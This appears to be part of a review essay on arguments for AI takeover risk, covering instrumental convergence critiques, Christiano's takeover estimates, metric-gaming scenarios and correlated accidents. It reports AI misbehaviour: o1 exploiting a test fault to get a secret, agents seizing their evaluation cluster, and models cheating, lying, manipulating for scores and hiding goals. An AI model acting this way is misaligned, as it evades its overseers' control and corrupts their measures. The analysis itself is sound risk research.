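In his version of instrumental convergence, Bostrom argues that because power would help with many goals, many intelligent agents will pursue it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) objects that this conclusion does not follow, and that it would be too weak to predict a catastrophe even if it did. That prediction requires showing that many agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help with most of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

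Gallow tests the thesis by supposing that an agent's desires are random and asking which choices those desires would make rational. In a one-off choice between two actions, neither is more likely to be the better one. When choices come in sequence, one action can be more likely to be better. For example, if the agent can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others, and taking a prize ends the game, it waits nine times out of ten because each prize is equally likely to be its favourite.

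This creates a bias towards choices that lead to further choices, but Gallow points out that such a bias is different from a drive to survive. Suppose the agent can either end a game safely or play Russian roulette, and if it survives a round, it gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so the bias favours playing. Gallow finds two other biases, towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require even this last one.)

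The first two biases can conflict when an agent considers seizing power. More plans start by gaining power than start without doing so, but those plans are also less predictable. In a discussion of an earlier draft, Gallow had no idea which bias would be stronger. The finished paper concludes that the thesis contains a little truth but is mostly false, and that only careful empirical work can show what future systems are likely to want.

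Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. He treats power as the range of results an agent can bring about, including gambles between outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose a position that offers everything another does and more. The agent may also give something up or take some risk to get there.

Real positions are rarely so easy to compare. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving a 1/9 chance of each of the others. In another, it can raise the chance of any single outcome to 1/4, leaving a 1/12 chance of each of the others. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the other nine equally will choose the first position, because it can rule out the bad outcome. An agent that likes only one outcome will choose the second, because its chance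 of success is 1/4 instead of 1/9. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can predict the more likely choice in every case without knowing more about the agent's goals.

The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent that maximizes expected utility will want this power unless it already expects to do very well without it or would have to give up too much to get it. So the thesis may predict little if future AI has many strong rivals, as powerful people do today, but it predicts a lot more if one system has a good chance of controlling everything. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should worry people.

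Gallow and Tarsney both assume that agents maximize expected utility, although Tarsney doubts that coherence arguments justify that assumption. Their results therefore don't automatically apply to systems that choose differently. An agent with preferential gaps or a strong dislike of taking control might pass up opportunities that a maximizer would take.

Thorstad also criticises Turner's theorem that most random rewards favour keeping options open. In that model, shutdown is a dead end, so few rewards favour it. Thorstad replaces the dead end with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent can count sheep forever but never leave. If the network is large enough, the same mathematics implies that most rewards favour entering it. If we believe this prediction, developers could make dangerous agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If we reject it because a clever agent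 would see that the states are much the same, we shouldn't rely on counting states to predict how an agent will react to shutdown.

Thorstad is less convincing about how badly training could go wrong. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But *ManagerBench* showed that a model can recognize that an option is harmful and choose it anyway, so a sensible answer doesn't guarantee that the model would act on it.

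The three papers show that we can't predict a takeover just because an agent has goals, though they don't show that a takeover is unlikely. An argument for catastrophe also needs premises about the goals and habits that training produces.

### Systems trained to succeed

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, make this kind of case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training a system to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to act as though it wants things. Hard tasks contain obstacles, so training rewards systems that notice when a plan has failed and keep trying others. A system that practises this on thousands of tasks will carry the habit over to new ones.

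One of their examples is a security test of OpenAI's model o1. The model had to break into a server and retrieve a secret, but a setup mistake had kept the server from starting. The model found another opening in the test environment, started the server itself and made it output the secret. Nobody had trained o1 to deal with that fault.

They also argue that a system may come to pursue goals very different from what its trainers rewarded. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provides energy, and people now make sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. An AI could likewise learn to value something that accompanied success in training but that nobody would want more of once the AI had better ways to get it.

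Good evidence supports the first half of this argument, since current agents often get around obstacles, including restrictions they should have respected. The evidence for the second half is weaker, because those agents were usually trying to finish their assigned tasks, and experiments have found that models' stated preferences often fail to guide their behavior. Persistence within a task could develop into goals that outlast the task, especially if developers train systems on longer and more open-ended work, but nobody has shown that it must. The book's title is a much stronger claim than this evidence supports.

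Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave a similar warning in three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to Wiblin's (2026) summary in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano thinks current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalize cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Turner would dispute that models want high scores for their own sake, but a general habit of clever cheating could be dangerous either way.

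Christiano's main example is an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computing cluster running their evaluation. According to Wiblin, Christiano thinks it unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take full control. Because of those exceptions, critics of the maximizer premise can accept this account and still doubt that more capable agents will acquire that ambition.

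BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes Christiano's estimate that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens in the world, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as helpless as one person facing the US army. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he puts the chance at something like a coin flip if the industry develops AI as fast as it can. He expects the chance to be much lower because he doesn't think the industry will go that fast, but he considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic government action.

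He also said that he has no mathematical model behind these figures, and that any number is a subjective opinion. In September he had estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as someone who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe, which makes his warning more notable. He changed his view because of fast progress in AI and what he has seen of its behaviour, and the change doesn't depend on any theorem about rational choice.

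### Many systems, each with a measurable goal

Christiano's 2019 post *What failure looks like* describes a slower catastrophe that needs no takeover plan. Machine learning makes it much easier to achieve goals that people can measure than goals they can't. It is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, or to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true. Companies and governments adopt systems that improve the measures, and for a while life gets better. Gradually, more of the improvement comes from manipulating the measures, and people lose their ability to steer society because they no longer understand what the systems are doing.

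Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 80% of them. One AI system prevents 100 burglaries, so reports fall from 800 to 720. Another prevents none but makes reporting so tedious that only half the victims bother, and reports fall to 500. A city that judges the systems by the number of reports will keep the second one.

Neither system has to search for an extreme plan, because the city does the selecting. Suppose the city compares two variants every month, keeps the one that scores higher, and builds the next pair from it. Each comparison applies up to one bit of selection, which adds up to as many as 120 bits in ten years. A designer could limit every system to mild optimization without limiting this total. The scenario therefore still depends on premise 5, that pressure on a flawed measure eventually harms people, but it does not need premises 2 to 4 to be true of any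 single AI.

The scenario depends on nobody correcting the measure. In the example, a survey of residents would reveal the unreported burglaries, and the city could switch to the first system. Correction becomes harder if the systems influence the surveys too, or if the people who profit from a bad measure also decide whether to replace it. Christiano's 2019 argument shows how many ordinary failures could add up, but it doesn't establish how often people will catch them.

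He also described a second, faster scenario, closer to Carlsmith's, in which training produces systems that seek influence because influence helped them perform well. These systems behave well until a shock, such as a war or a natural disaster, causes many automated systems to fail together, and people can't regain control.

### Disorganized but far more capable

Some people who accept that AI may never be very coherent are still worried. One commenter on the hot mess research compared people to ants living beside a much more capable neighbour. If the neighbour has opinions about how things should be, the ants' opinions will soon stop mattering, even if the neighbour doesn't maximize anything. Humans already decide what happens to gorillas, even though they break their resolutions and run companies that work against themselves.

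A large advantage can make up for a lot of waste. Suppose a million copies of an AI disagree, with 55% working for one result and 45% working equally hard against it. Ninety per cent of their effort cancels out, but the rest still equals the work of 100,000 copies. If each copy had chosen its side by a coin flip, the difference would typically be only about 1,000 copies. So the argument works only if the copies have some settled preferences, though these can be far less orderly than a single utility function.

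Carlsmith cautions against relying on the comparison with animals, because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to design humans, whereas people choose how to train AI and can test it before giving it power. Some of the AI's settled preferences might also favour people.

Another difficulty is that taking control from people who resist would be a long and complicated project. A system that changed its aims halfway through would probably fail, so a more disorganized system would need larger advantages of other kinds. If Grace is right that incoherence creates pressure to become more coherent, a disorganized system may also become better organized. On the other hand, people might lose out even if no system set out to take control. Two groups of AI systems could disagree about everything else and still both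 want the land and energy that people use, as competing farmers have together cleared forests.

### Whether accidents stay small

"The Hot Mess of AI" suggests that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents. Accidents are generally easier to correct than failures in which a system deliberately resists correction. Carlsmith notes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a capable system that sought power would work against the people trying to contain it.

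How far an accident spreads depends on what the system controls and how many others share its faults. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use different software, and each program has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. About 10 hospitals will have trouble, and the others can take their patients. If all the hospitals rely on the same model, and it has a 1% chance of hitting a shared flaw that day, the expected number of failures is still 10. But probably either no hospital fails or all 1,000 fail at once, leaving nowhere to send the patients. In this respect, errors that vary from one attempt to the next are safer than errors that every copy makes together.

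Some accidents also spread by themselves. Carlsmith says pathogens and computer viruses resemble a power-seeking AI more closely than contamination does, although neither can plan. An agent that copied itself to other machines because of a badly written instruction could be hard to remove even if it had no wish to survive.

In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano said that incidents like the one at OpenAI had caused only "very small-scale harms", but that similar behaviour in much more powerful systems might do irreversible harm. He also expects people to find much of AI development extremely hard to follow, so they will need AI to check other AI. People can correct an accident only if they notice it in time and know what to change, and both are harder if the AI doing the checking has the same fault.

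Bales has described another possibility, in which AI causes several problems, such as disinformation and a growing concentration of wealth and power, that make each other harder to solve. A society that could deal with any one of them might fail to cope with all of them together. Like Christiano's slower scenario, this involves no AI with the goal of taking over.

### Where the critics stand

Shah, Ngo, Thornley, Bales and Drexler reject different steps of the original argument, but none of them concludes that advanced AI is safe. Shah later worked on research showing that a system can learn the wrong goal even when its designers reward the right thing. In one experiment, an agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then kept cutting as fast as it could in new places until none were left. Ngo and Bales wrote a chapter, *Deceit and power*, on how misaligned goals could arise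 in machine learning. Thorstad cites it for the concern that systems with such goals may have reason to hide them.

| Critic | What he rejects | What he accepts about flawed objectives | What risk he still sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | That coherent preferences imply goals (premise 3) | A utility function that is wrong about something general can be dangerous to maximize, and training can produce the wrong goal even with a correct measure | People will probably build goal-directed systems, especially if they use deep reinforcement learning |
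| Ngo | That formal coherence is a useful way to predict real behaviour (premises 2 and 3) | Goals that work well in training can lead to bad behaviour in new situations | Systems with misaligned goals may deceive people and seek power |
| Thornley | That avoiding dominated strategies requires complete preferences (premise 2) | An agent may learn goals its designers didn't intend, so they need to be able to shut it down | A capable agent may prevent or cause its own shutdown |
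| Bales | That a competent AI must be coherent in every situation (premise 2) | The same as Ngo, in their joint chapter | Misaligned systems may seek power, and separate harms from AI may make one another worse |
| Drexler | That high capability requires lasting goals or open-ended search (premises 3 and 4) | A service can gain by manipulating the people who judge its work, and competition can encourage this | Someone will probably build a dangerous agent unless others prevent it |
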